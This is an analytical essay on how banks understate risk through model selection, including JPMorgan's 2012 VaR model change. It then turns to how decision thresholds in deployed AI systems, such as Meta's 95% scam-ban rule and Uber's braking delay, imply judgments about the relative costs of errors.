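*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) found a similar pattern in the United States, where regulators collect data on large loans that several banks share. It compared 15 banks' default estimates on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. The banks sharing a loan were assessing the same borrower at the same time, so differences between borrowers cannot explain their disagreements. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median for the banks sharing each loan, and another's averaged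 69% above it.

A bank with a capital ratio one percentage point lower gave risk estimates about 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7%. The effect was smaller for publicly listed companies, about which outsiders know more. The largest reduction in a loan portfolio's risk-weighted assets, the total on which capital requirements depend, was about a third in the working paper but 20% in slides by Plosser and Santos. The abstract of the published article, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), still links low capital to low estimates but doesn't give the size of the effect.

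This method measures how far banks' estimates differ from each other, but it can't show which bank is right. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) studied nine large American banks and also found wide disagreement about the same loans, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently high or low. Much of the disagreement may therefore be noise, though such noise also gives a bank several plausible numbers to choose from.

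### How estimates fall without a lie

A risk estimate can be too low for three reasons. *Shading* is reporting a figure below one's own best estimate. *Selection* is choosing among defensible estimates partly because of the results they give. *Honest error* is being wrong for reasons unrelated to the answer the bank wants.

Choosing among estimates can bias a bank's risk figure even when every estimate is sound. Suppose a bank's analysts produce five estimates of the same risk, using different but defensible data windows and methods. The estimates are right on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10%. If the bank adopts the lowest, it understates the risk by about 12% on average, because the lowest of five draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The understatement is about 6% with two estimates and 15% with ten.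 Adopting the median of the five would introduce no bias.

If returns are normally distributed, understating VaR by 12% turns a 99% VaR into a 98% VaR, a change that backtesting often fails to catch. The only thing wrong with the chosen model is the reason for choosing it, so a reviewer who sees only the model will find no fault.

The example assumes that the five errors are independent, but analysts who use similar data will make some of the same errors. If the correlation between errors is 0.5, choosing the lowest estimate understates risk by about 8%. The shared part of the error is the same whichever estimate the bank picks.

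Banks can also understate risk without anyone deliberately choosing the lowest estimate. Suppose managers expect roughly the right figure and accept any estimate below it, but ask the analysts to redo any estimate above it with fresh data and then accept the second result. With the same 10% scatter, this understates risk by about 4% on average. Each request to check a surprisingly high estimate is reasonable, but the results are biased because managers don't also check the low ones.

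Competition can have the same effect across banks. If five banks honestly assess a borrower and the most optimistic one wins the loan, its risk estimate will be about 12% too low on average, even though no one at that bank selected a favorable estimate. Behn and colleagues consider this "winner's curse" as an explanation for their results. It fits their finding that the understatement was concentrated in new loans, but it fits less well with the interest rates. A bank that won business through optimism would presumably charge lower rates, and these loans had higher rates.

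### Following other banks

Banks can also choose a model based on what other banks use. Mariathasan and colleagues report that modelling choices have become more alike over time, in line with other recent research. They describe this as a move toward stricter models under closer supervision, but their count of simulation methods suggests the opposite. By 2020, fewer than a third of the banks they studied used Monte Carlo simulation, which they found gives higher and more accurate estimates.

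Convergence in banks' risk estimates is partly evidence against strategic modelling, since a bank that stays close to its peers has less room to lower its estimate. But Plosser and Santos warn that comparisons between banks could lead each bank to report what it expects the others to report. They liken this to Keynes's beauty contest, in which entrants win by picking the faces that other entrants will pick. The estimates of a bank that behaves this way no longer reflect what it knows about its own borrowers, and using that knowledge was the main reason for having internal models.

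A bias that all banks share is also harder to detect. If all 15 banks in the study by Plosser and Santos had understated every default probability by a further 20%, each would have been the same percentage away from the median as before. Only a comparison with actual defaults, like the one in Germany, would show the further understatement. Mariathasan and colleagues add that banks with similar models are vulnerable to the same blind spots, so they are likely to be wrong at the same time.

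### Telling shading, selection and error apart

| Evidence | Shading | Selection | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most errors understate risk | Expected | Expected | Possible if models share a blind spot |
| Understatement grows when capital is scarce | Expected | Expected | Possible if weak banks also have weak models |
| The bank prices loans as if risk were higher | Expected | Possible | Possible if the model leaves out what lenders know |
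| Discarded estimates were mostly higher | Possible | Expected | Not expected |

The German study gives the best evidence that honest error is not the whole explanation. The errors depended on whether the estimate determined capital, and they were worst where a low estimate saved the most capital. Honest errors should not follow that pattern. The models that determined capital were also slightly better at predicting which borrowers would default, so the banks had not simply chosen their worst models to be the first used for setting capital.

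Behn and colleagues also consider whether the rules made the models worse by requiring banks to keep using an approved model even after conditions changed. If so, banks with more freedom should have done better. But loans under the version of the rules that gave banks more freedom had lower capital requirements and higher losses. These are averages, though, and most of the differences were not statistically significant once Behn and colleagues controlled for the bank and the borrower.

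Plosser and Santos examine other innocent explanations. Banks that had just suffered losses might have learned that their loans were risky, but then they should have raised their estimates. Unskilled banks should make errors in both directions. Banks might also join only the loans about which they are unusually optimistic. Some evidence supports this, but the link with capital remains after accounting for it. The link also appears among lead banks, which arrange the loans and are less free to decline them.

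Plosser and Santos report that the link between low capital and low risk estimates also appears within a single bank over time, so a permanent difference in boldness between banks cannot explain it. Boldness would also be an unlikely reason for a low estimate, because a bank with a large appetite for risk has a reason to make a loan with a 2% chance of default, but no reason to call the chance 1%.

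Separating shading from selection requires evidence of what people at the bank believed, and interest rates come closest to providing it. The German banks charged more for the loans that they reported as safer, which suggests that somebody knew the risk was higher. But Behn and colleagues had to infer these rates from loan balances and companies' interest payments, and could do so for only a small part of their sample. Rates also depend on things other than default risk, such as how much competition a bank faces. In the American data, default estimates from banks with little capital explained less of the variation in loan prices, but Plosser and Santos could run that test on only eight banks.

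Even good data on prices would leave some doubt, because the people who set a loan's price may not be the people who build the risk model. A loan officer may know that a company's management is weak and charge a higher rate for it, while the model has no input for that knowledge. Behn and colleagues suggest that model-based rules weaken a bank's incentive to record such unfavorable information. They found no significant drop in the risk estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the new rules. A supervisor would easily have noticed such a drop. Risk was understated more on loans that banks made after the reform. This looks more like banks selecting certain loans, or not looking for unfavorable information when it suited them, than like someone lowering the estimates by hand.

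To settle the question for any one bank, an investigator would need to know which estimates the staff considered, how each would have affected the bank's capital, and why they rejected the ones they didn't use. Such records were not available for any of the four studies, but the investigators of JPMorgan's 2012 trading losses had access to them.

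## Changing the model instead of the positions at JPMorgan in 2012

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit because it had been adding to its positions. It ended the breach by adopting a new model that reported half as much risk, then kept adding to its positions. The positions lost at least $6.2 billion, and regulators in the United States and Britain fined the bank $1.02 billion. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a staff report with exhibits, reproduces the emails in which employees discussed the breach, the model and the limit at the time.

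JPMorgan also investigated itself, through a task force of its own managers. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) announces the task force's report and states that a committee of the board agreed with its substance. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, doubted the task force's independence because its stated view of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was the one Dimon had already reached about himself. That is a good reason to be cautious about its judgments of senior people, but its findings about the model are easier to trust because most of them embarrass the bank.

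### The portfolio and the breach

The Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, about $350 billion at the end of 2011, mostly in highly rated bonds. It also ran a much riskier portfolio of credit default swaps, which work somewhat like insurance. The buyer pays regular premiums, and the seller pays out if a named borrower defaults. The portfolio was supposed to offset part of the bank's exposure to defaults.

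*JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014) describes the conflicting orders that the traders received. In December 2011, Dimon and the chief financial officer told the office to shrink the portfolio because new rules would soon require more capital for it. But the traders were also expected to keep the cost of shrinking it low and to remain able to profit from unexpected bankruptcies. They estimated that selling a share of everything could cost about half a billion dollars. The senior trader, Bruno Iksil, proposed buying more protection against defaults by risky companies and selling protection on safer ones to cover some of the premiums. The portfolio's net notional value, meaning the amount insured after offsetting contracts cancel out, grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. Other traders noticed the size of the positions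 and called Iksil the London Whale.

The office had a VaR limit of $95 million and the whole bank had one of $125 million, both for one day at 95% confidence. In January the office exceeded both for four days in a row. According to an internal email, VaR had risen steadily since the end of December as the traders added contracts on risky companies "to balance the book". The bank's rules required a unit that exceeded its limit to start reducing its exposure immediately, unless everyone who had set or accepted the limit approved an exception.

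### Four ways to end a breach

On 27 January the office's VaR was $132 million under the old model. There are four ways to bring that figure back within a $95 million limit. The table assumes that VaR is proportional to the size of the positions.

| Way to end the breach | Positions | Measured VaR | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the positions | 28% smaller | $95 million | $95 million |
| Raise the limit | Unchanged | $132 million | $132 million or more |
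| Change the model | Unchanged | $66 million | $95 million |
| Reclassify some positions so that they no longer count | Unchanged | $95 million or less | $95 million |

Cutting the positions is the only option that reduces what the bank can lose. It is also the only one with an immediate cost to the traders, who have to sell at whatever price the market offers and report the loss.

JPMorgan first raised the limit. On 23 January, Dimon replied "I approve" to an emailed request, and the bank's limit rose to $140 million until the end of the month. The approval was brief, but it left a good record of who accepted more risk, how much and for how long. It is less clear what Dimon thought he was accepting. The bank's notice of the breach also said that a better model was nearly ready and would cut the office's VaR by 44%, to $57 million. A reader could easily take the higher limit as a stopgap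 until the measurement improved, rather than a decision to run more risk. The board later halved Dimon's pay for 2012, to $11.5 million, saying that a chief executive bears ultimate responsibility for such failures. Its announcement doesn't mention his approval of the higher limit.

### The new model

The office had been working on a new VaR model since 2011 because its staff believed the old one overstated the portfolio's risk. The developer, Patrick Hagan, worked in the London office alongside the traders. According to the task force, he had never built a VaR model before and did not get the help he asked for.

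JPMorgan required a separate Model Review Group to approve new models, in line with federal guidance issued the year before. The group's reviewers noticed that the office calculated VaR in a series of spreadsheets, with staff copying data by hand from one to the next, and described this as "error prone" and hard to scale up. They did little backtesting, partly because the office lacked the necessary records of its past positions. They approved the model anyway, with an action plan under which the office would automate the calculation. The task force found that the reviewers had no basis for thinking the office could do this in time, and that nobody checked afterward whether it had.

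The new model took effect on 30 January and cut the office's VaR for 27 January from $132 million to $66 million. JPMorgan did not adopt a proposal to lower the office's limit to $70 million at the same time.

At least one of the spreadsheets contained a mistake. The spreadsheet was supposed to calculate the relative change in a rate by dividing the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice the average. For a rise from 2.0% to 2.2%, it gave 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The task force thought this probably halved the volatility in the affected calculations, though it could not say how many instruments were affected or how much of the fall in VaR came from the mistake. The model also used prices for thinly traded contracts that stayed the same for days at a time, which made those contracts look less volatile than they were.

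JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) says the errors were discovered in early May, when the bank went back to the old model. In April the bank had told investors that the office's VaR averaged $67 million in the first quarter, without mentioning that the model had changed. In May it corrected the figure to $129 million.

### Was the change meant to free the traders?

The bank says it did not change the model to give the traders more room, and this claim has some merit. The project began months before the breach, the staff's complaints about the old model seem to have been sincere, and banks do need to correct models that overstate risk. Nobody has shown that the spreadsheet mistake was deliberate. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019) describes the new model as a response to the breach, which fits the model's January timing better than the project's origin.

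Emails collected by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations explain the timing of the approval. During the breach, an employee remarked that Hagan's model was "in line with the 70 VAR" and hoped for approval "as we speak". Another urged colleagues to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation and QR", QR being the bank's quantitative research group. In a third email, written just before the approval, the office's VaR for the same day's positions was about $76 million under the new model and more than $115 million under the old one. The sender concluded, "Limit issues should therefore cease beginning from Monday." The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of this pressure and may have been more willing to overlook the model's flaws.

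These emails show that people in the office wanted the model approved quickly because it would end the breach, but they don't show that anyone knew the new figure was wrong. This was probably selection combined with honest error, rather than shading. The staff had a plausible reason to prefer the new model, but such a large fall in VaR should have made them suspicious rather than impatient for approval.

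The office's treatment of another risk measure supports this reading. For part of its capital requirement, the bank calculated a "comprehensive risk measure", the loss that certain credit portfolios should exceed in only one year out of a thousand. At the beginning of March, Peter Weiland, the office's head of market risk, received results two to three times higher than before and wrote that they looked like "garbage". One of them was $6.3 billion. It was close to the eventual loss partly by luck, since the measure is not a forecast, but it did indicate that the portfolio could lose billions. The office dismissed the measure before finding out why it had risen, even though it had accepted a model with known defects that halved its VaR.

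### Dividing the portfolio between two capital models

The traders also had a capital target to meet, and here too the office argued about measurement. In January it calculated the portfolio's risk-weighted assets at $20.9 billion, while the quantitative research group's average for December was $40.3 billion. Trading between those dates is unlikely to explain the gap, because the portfolio was growing. A March email about priorities warned that the office could not defend its positions if it really had to reduce the portfolio, and added: "We need to win on the methodology and then the diversification."

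One idea was to reclassify positions. The comprehensive risk measure applied to tranches, which are slices of the losses on a group of companies, and to the contracts that hedged them. Contracts on whole indices of companies could instead fall under another capital model. Suppose an index contract adds $300 million to the capital requirement under that other model, but only $100 million under the comprehensive risk measure, where it offsets some of the tranches. Moving it to the comprehensive risk measure lowers the requirement by $200 million without the bank buying or selling anything.

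Hagan proposed dividing the portfolio between the two models in whichever way produced the lowest total. Such a division can be proper, because a contract that really hedges a tranche belongs with that tranche, and the rules allow for this. It depends on whether the division follows the way the bank manages its risks or follows the capital charge, and Hagan wrote openly in his emails about optimizing the charge. In a recorded phone call, a colleague in quantitative research told him that the topic was sensitive and better discussed without email. Reclassification is probably the hardest of the four responses for an outsider to detect, because the positions, the limit and both models stay the same.

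### The limit that the office obeyed

A fifth response is to ignore the breach. According to the subcommittee's staff, the office breached its limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Zeissler and colleagues report that its managers heeded only one of these limits. That limit capped how much the portfolio's value could change if the spread on every contract (roughly the price of default insurance) rose by a tenth, for instance from 2.0% to 2.2%. The traders breached it on 22 March, and Ina Drew, who ran the office, ordered them to stop trading when she learned of the breach the next day.

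This measure had an advantage over VaR. It did not depend on how volatile or correlated prices had been in the past, which left less to argue about. But Drew was already worried about the size of the positions and the capital they required, so the measure may not have been the only reason for her decision.

It also came too late. According to an April email, the bank's net position in one index was $82 billion, as much as the whole market traded in that index over 10 to 15 days. If the bank had limited itself to a tenth of daily trading, it would have needed about five to seven months to close the position. Other investors knew roughly what it had to sell and traded against it, and the losses kept growing until December.

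A one-day VaR cannot reflect this danger, whichever model produces it. Even under the old model, the office's average VaR for the first quarter was slightly below the figure for 27 January, which suggests that the old model captured little of the growth in February and March. An accurate VaR would have kept the office in breach, but it would not have shown how hard the positions would be to sell.

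### Why the regulator asked nothing

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, received emails at the time about the January breach and the new model, including the forecast that VaR would fall by 44%. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations criticized the OCC for not investigating the breaches or questioning the model.

The emails probably explain part of the regulator's silence. They reported the breach together with its fix, so the regulator seemed to have nothing left to solve. The office's main business also looked safe, since its bonds had an average rating of AA+, and a few hundred billion dollars of such bonds could easily distract from a smaller portfolio of derivatives. Most importantly, no rule required examiners to treat a large fall in measured risk as a warning, and supervisors normally have less reason to contact a bank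 that reports less risk.

The regulators later admitted that the first news stories about the Whale, on 6 April, had surprised them. It took press reports and large losses to make the OCC's examiners skeptical. By May, an internal OCC email described the portfolio as a "make believe voodoo magic" hedge.

### What would have exposed the choice

The bank could have run both models side by side for longer before switching. Lesley Daniels Webster, who ran market risk at JPMorgan until 2005, says in Treasury & Risk's *Iksil Took Big Risks for Years* (2012) that banks usually test a new model alongside the old one for about three months. The January email shows that the office compared the two models but treated the difference as good news.

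Three months would have been enough to test a difference this large. An accurate 95% VaR should produce about three exceptions in 63 trading days. If the old model was right and returns were normal, a VaR half as large would produce about thirteen. The old model would also have stayed in use until the end of April, so the office would have been over its limit for most of that time. The bank as a whole would probably have been over its own limit too, and Dimon would have had to approve repeated extensions, each for a larger portfolio.

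Such a test works only if the reported losses are accurate, because a loss left out of the daily result cannot count as an exception. From January the traders valued their largest positions at whichever end of the market price range suited them, and the bank later had to reduce its first-quarter revenue by $660 million. On 10 April they reported a loss of $5.7 million for the day, then revised it to $394.7 million. A parallel run therefore needs prices from someone other than the traders, though at JPMorgan even the staff who were supposed to check the valuations raised no objection.

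The bank should also have reset the limit when it changed the model. To keep the same restriction on the same positions, it could multiply the old limit by the ratio of the new VaR to the old one:

new limit = $95 million × (66 ÷ 132) = $47.5 million

The office's VaR of $66 million would still have exceeded that limit by 39%. The proposed limit of $70 million would have ended the breach, because it was equivalent to $140 million under the old model. Leaving the limit at $95 million was equivalent to raising it to $190 million, an unusually large increase to request from Dimon by email.

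In practice, people choose risk limits by looking at the figures they are used to and deciding how much more they can stand, so a limit depends on the model that produced those figures. The case would be different if the bank had chosen $95 million without reference to any model, as the amount it was willing to lose on a bad day. A defender of the new model could then fairly argue that the office was within the bank's appetite all along, if the expected loss under a better model was only $66 million. The ratio used to scale the limit also holds only for the portfolio on which the bank calculates it. The scaled limit is therefore best used as a default. Anyone who wants a higher one can ask for it, and the request then goes on record as a decision to take more risk. The same rule would suit a face-match threshold when the police replace the algorithm, since an old threshold has no fixed meaning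 on a new scale of scores.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that federal regulators require banks to disclose any new model that materially lowers a portfolio's measured risk or capital requirement when they start using it, and that the regulators investigate each such model. This would have applied to JPMorgan's model on 30 January, when the portfolio was still far smaller than it became. It would also counteract the usual bias in checking, because a bank's staff have more reason to question a model that raises their risk figures than one that lowers them.

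The drawback is that honest corrections would take longer. If supervisors had investigated every change that lowered capital requirements in the count by Mariathasan and colleagues, each bank would have faced roughly one inquiry every two years, which seems bearable. There would be fewer inquiries if "materially" excluded small changes. Inside JPMorgan, the board's review committee similarly asked for regular reports to directors on model approvals, important limits and how managers respond when a unit exceeds those limits. Such reports would help most if they showed these items together, because the breach, the new model and the unchanged limit at JPMorgan each looked fairly ordinary on its own.

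A fixed trigger also gives people a reason to stay just below it. If an inquiry starts when a model change lowers VaR by 20%, three successive changes of 19% would cut VaR by almost half without starting an inquiry. To catch this, the supervisor would have to add up all the changes to a portfolio's models over a year or more, including the effect of moving positions from one model to another.

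## Decision thresholds in deployed AI and the costs they imply

At JPMorgan, people looked at a risk figure and then decided what to do about it, but many AI systems act without a person making that decision. The software estimates how likely it is that an advertiser is a scammer, or that a pedestrian is in the car's path, and acts when the score or probability is above a set level, called the *decision threshold*. Under certain conditions, an outsider who knows the threshold can calculate how much worse one kind of error would have to be than the other for that threshold to make sense.

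### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a platform's software estimates the probability p that an advertiser is a scammer, and the platform can either ban the advertiser or do nothing. Banning an honest advertiser is a *false positive*, and letting a scammer stay is a *false negative*. Let C(FP) and C(FN) be the costs of these errors, each measured relative to making the correct decision.

A ban is a mistake only if the advertiser is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(FP). Doing nothing is a mistake only if the advertiser is a scammer, so its expected cost is p × C(FN). The platform should ban when

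(1 − p) × C(FP) < p × C(FN)

which is true whenever p is greater than

t = C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN))

If a wrongful ban costs $300 and a missed scammer costs $100, the threshold for a ban is a 75% chance that the advertiser is a scammer. At 80%, a ban has an expected cost of $60 and doing nothing has an expected cost of $80, so the platform should ban the advertiser. At 70%, the expected costs are $90 and $70, so it should not.

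The formula also works backwards, because C(FP) / C(FN) = t / (1 − t).

| Threshold | Cost ratio at which it makes sense |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | A false negative is 9 times as bad as a false positive |
| 0.50 | The two errors are equally bad |
| 0.91 | A false positive is 10 times as bad as a false negative |
| 0.95 | A false positive is 19 times as bad |
| 0.99 | A false positive is 99 times as bad |

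The English jurist William Blackstone proposed the 10 to 1 ratio for criminal trials in the eighteenth century, when he wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Near the top of the scale, small changes in the threshold greatly change the implied ratio. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the ratio by more than five.

### Conditions for the inference

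The probabilities have to be *calibrated*, which means, for example, that 95% of the advertisers with a score of 0.95 are scammers. Calibration often fails when conditions change. Suppose engineers train a model on equal numbers of scammers and honest advertisers, but only one in twenty advertisers on the platform is a scammer. Unless the engineers correct for this, only half of the advertisers with a score of 0.95 are scammers, and managers who set the ban threshold at that score may believe they are being more careful with honest advertisers than they are.

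Comparing a chosen threshold with its neighbors can show how an institution weighs missed people against wrong matches, even when the score is not a probability. A face-match score of 0.80, for example, does not mean an 80% chance that two pictures show the same person. The National Physical Laboratory's test can be scaled to a thousand searches where the database contains the person sought and a thousand where it doesn't. On that scale, a threshold of 0.80 finds 16 more of the people sought than 0.85 does, and lists a wrong person in 25 more searches. Lowering it to 0.75 finds 5 more people and lists a wrong person in 104 more searches. A police force that prefers 0.80 to both neighbors is therefore acting as if finding one more person were worth between 1.6 and 21 searches that list a wrong one. If the database contains the person sought in only one search in ten, rather than half, the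 range is about 14 to 187.

The formula also assumes that each error has its own fixed cost. That is doubtful for alarms, because a nurse who has just heard fifty false ones may ignore the next real one.

The most important condition is that C(FP) and C(FN) include the costs to everyone affected. Suppose a wrongful ban costs the platform $10 and the advertiser $20, while a missed scammer costs the platform $2 in complaints and the victims $98. If the platform counts only its own costs, its best threshold is 10 / 12, or 0.83. If it counts everyone's, the threshold is 30 / 130, or 0.23. An observer therefore can't tell from a high threshold alone whether an institution cares a great deal about wrongly accused customers or doesn't count the victims of the scams it misses.

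### Can engineers leave the value judgment to others?

An engineer might object that choosing a threshold is somebody else's job, and that a model only supplies facts. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can make this separation. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that they cannot. His argument has five steps:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
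2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, so scientists make value judgments as part of their work.

Rudner argued, for example, that people should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The threshold formula expresses his fourth step as arithmetic.

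Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should report probabilities, and people who face a decision should combine these with their own judgment of how bad each possible error would be. One hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of evidence could suit them all. The evidence that a batch of vaccine is pure might be strong enough to justify giving it to animals but not to children.

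Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 0.9. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a statement about it. Jeffrey seems right, but his answer works best for an ideal scientist whose probabilities follow directly from the evidence.

Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that real scientists have more trouble, because they make value judgments before they calculate any probability, when they choose methods and decide how to describe the data. One of her examples is a study that looked for liver tumors in rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who later examined the same slides counted different numbers of tumors, because some slides were borderline. Calling a borderline slide a tumor risks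 overstating the danger, and calling it healthy risks understating it. In keeping with Jeffrey's view, a scientist could report the borderline cases as uncertain. That is good practice for a few dozen cases, but a machine-learning model may depend on millions of labels, and few of the people who use its output will ever see them. Banks face a similar problem when they choose among defensible models.

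Jeffrey's reply has a further difficulty when a system acts on its own estimates. A weather forecaster can announce a 30% chance of rain and let each listener decide whether to take an umbrella. But an advertising platform can't have a person review each of its billions of estimates, and a self-driving car may have only a second to brake, so somebody has to choose the threshold in advance. Rudner's first step is therefore true of whoever puts such a system into use, even if it is wrong about scientists.

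Jeffrey's division of labor is still useful as advice. Engineers can supply calibrated probabilities and leave the threshold to someone accountable for the losses. This is harder with a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking, because it may have no separate threshold. How it balances different errors then depends on the examples and rewards its developers used in training.

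### Meta's 95% rule

The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints Horwitz's November 2025 article on internal Meta documents. According to the documents, Meta's automated systems estimate the chance that an advertiser is committing fraud, and Meta bans the advertiser only if that chance is at least 95%. Below that threshold, Meta charges likely scammers more in its ad auctions.

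If banning and doing nothing were the only options, the 95% rule would make sense only if a wrongful ban were 19 times as bad as a missed scammer. That would give advertisers more protection than Blackstone wanted for people accused of crimes. Among a hundred advertisers who each had a 90% chance of being scammers, Meta would leave about 90 scammers in business to spare about 10 honest firms. A wrongful ban is a serious harm, since a small shop may get most of its customers through Facebook. But a scammer can take many people's savings. According to the documents, users who click on one scam ad also tend to see more of them, because Meta's software selects ads to match people's interests.

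The higher prices, which Meta calls "penalty bids", change the calculation. The 95% threshold now separates a ban from a higher price, rather than a ban from nothing. Suppose the higher price prevents 60% of the harm a scammer would do and costs an honest advertiser a tenth as much as a ban. Let a missed scammer cost 1 if Meta does nothing, and let a wrongful ban cost k. At a probability of 0.95, a ban and a higher price have equal expected costs when

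0.05 × k = 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.1 × k

This gives k = 8.4, less than half of 19, but the estimate depends on how well the penalty works. If the penalty prevented 90% of the harm, k would be only 2.1, and Meta's rule would be fairly close to treating the two errors equally. If it prevented 10%, k would be 19 again. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that tests showed a decline in scam reports and a slight decline in ad revenue, but he did not give the size of either.

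The 95% rule may instead reflect Meta's own finances. Scammers pay for ads just as honest advertisers do, so banning either loses revenue. A company that considered only its own money would ban an advertiser when the probability of fraud times the damage a scammer does to the company, through fines, complaints and lost users, exceeded the revenue from that advertiser. A threshold of 0.95 would then mean that a scammer costs Meta only about 5% more than it pays, not that Meta considers wrongful bans terrible.

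Expected fines alone would not justify banning any advertisers. According to the documents, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, while the scam ads with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. Since Meta does ban advertisers, it must also consider other factors. Stone said that users, legitimate advertisers and Meta itself do not want scams on its platforms.

According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take actions that could cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Stone replied that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

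If such a cap is binding, the threshold no longer depends on the costs of errors. The team would ban the most suspicious advertisers first and stop when it reached the cap. If the average loss to a victim then doubled, the cost ratio would fall from 19:1 to 9.5:1, and a threshold based on costs would drop from 0.95 to about 0.90. A threshold set by the cap would stay at 0.95. The 95% rule might therefore reflect only how much revenue Meta was willing to give up.

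It is hard to say how tight the cap was. An allowance of $135 million is about 4% of what the ads with the highest legal risk earned in six months. But when Meta removes an ad from an auction, another advertiser usually takes its place, so Meta loses less than the price of the ad. Meta also planned to cut scams and other banned ads from an estimated 10.1% of its revenue in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. It could hardly have done this if every dollar of lost scam revenue had counted toward a cap of 0.15%. The cap may have applied only to net losses, or only to one team's new measures.

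The targets are a written risk appetite, measured in units close to the harm. The later targets are 6% for the end of 2026 and 5.8% for 2027. Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads, and said the true figure was lower but declined to provide it.

Other settings were at least as important as the 95% rule. According to the documents, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some high-spending accounts collected more than 500 strikes without losing access. A large account runs more ads, so it would collect more strikes even if it were no more dishonest. A limit on the share of ads with strikes would account for this without exempting big customers.

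Meta's definition of fraud also mattered. When police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, its staff found only 23% broke its rules. The rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", and included offers of fake concert tickets, and of jobs at companies the advertisers falsely claimed to represent. This is Douglas's point about borderline slides. A model trained on such rules could be perfectly calibrated and still give an obvious scam a low fraud score.

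Horwitz does not report who chose 95% or why, but the pressure on the people who worked with it is clearer. Meta was planning up to $72 billion of capital spending in 2025, much of it for AI, and a 2025 document warned that a sudden loss of scam revenue could upset its business projections. In October 2024, executives presented what they called a moderate approach to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It concentrated on countries where they expected regulators to act soon. According to one document, the leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was Meta's policy.

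The people who clicked on the ads bore most of the loss. Meta's safety staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States, though this figure includes scams that did not use ads. Stone said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. That is probably a real improvement, but some users may have stopped reporting scams because Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages in 2023.

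A second article that the Pulitzer Prizes reprinted, by Horwitz and Tham, gives better evidence that Meta could have done more. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9%. Meta then paused the team's work and disbanded it, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had ordered staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. Even so, the temporary drop shows that Meta was technically able to reduce fraud below its earlier level.

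The case also appears in the OECD's public database of AI incidents. *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025), an entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the harm partly to "insufficient blocking thresholds". The software may have worked as Meta intended, so the entry treats the choice of a setting, like a malfunction, as a possible cause of an incident.

### Uber's one-second delay

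On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the settings that governed the car's brakes.

When Uber's software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited one second before responding. During that second it checked whether the danger was real, and the human operator was supposed to take over if necessary. The operator got no alert when the delay began. Uber said it introduced the delay because false alarms would have caused extreme and unnecessary maneuvers. The delay works like a higher threshold, because the car acts only if the danger persists.

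Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents over the previous year and a half, and in 25 of these another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those crashes followed a false alarm.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her previous movements each time the classification changed. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had recognized and tracked them as a pedestrian. It did not detect that she was in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. It waited for a second, then sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

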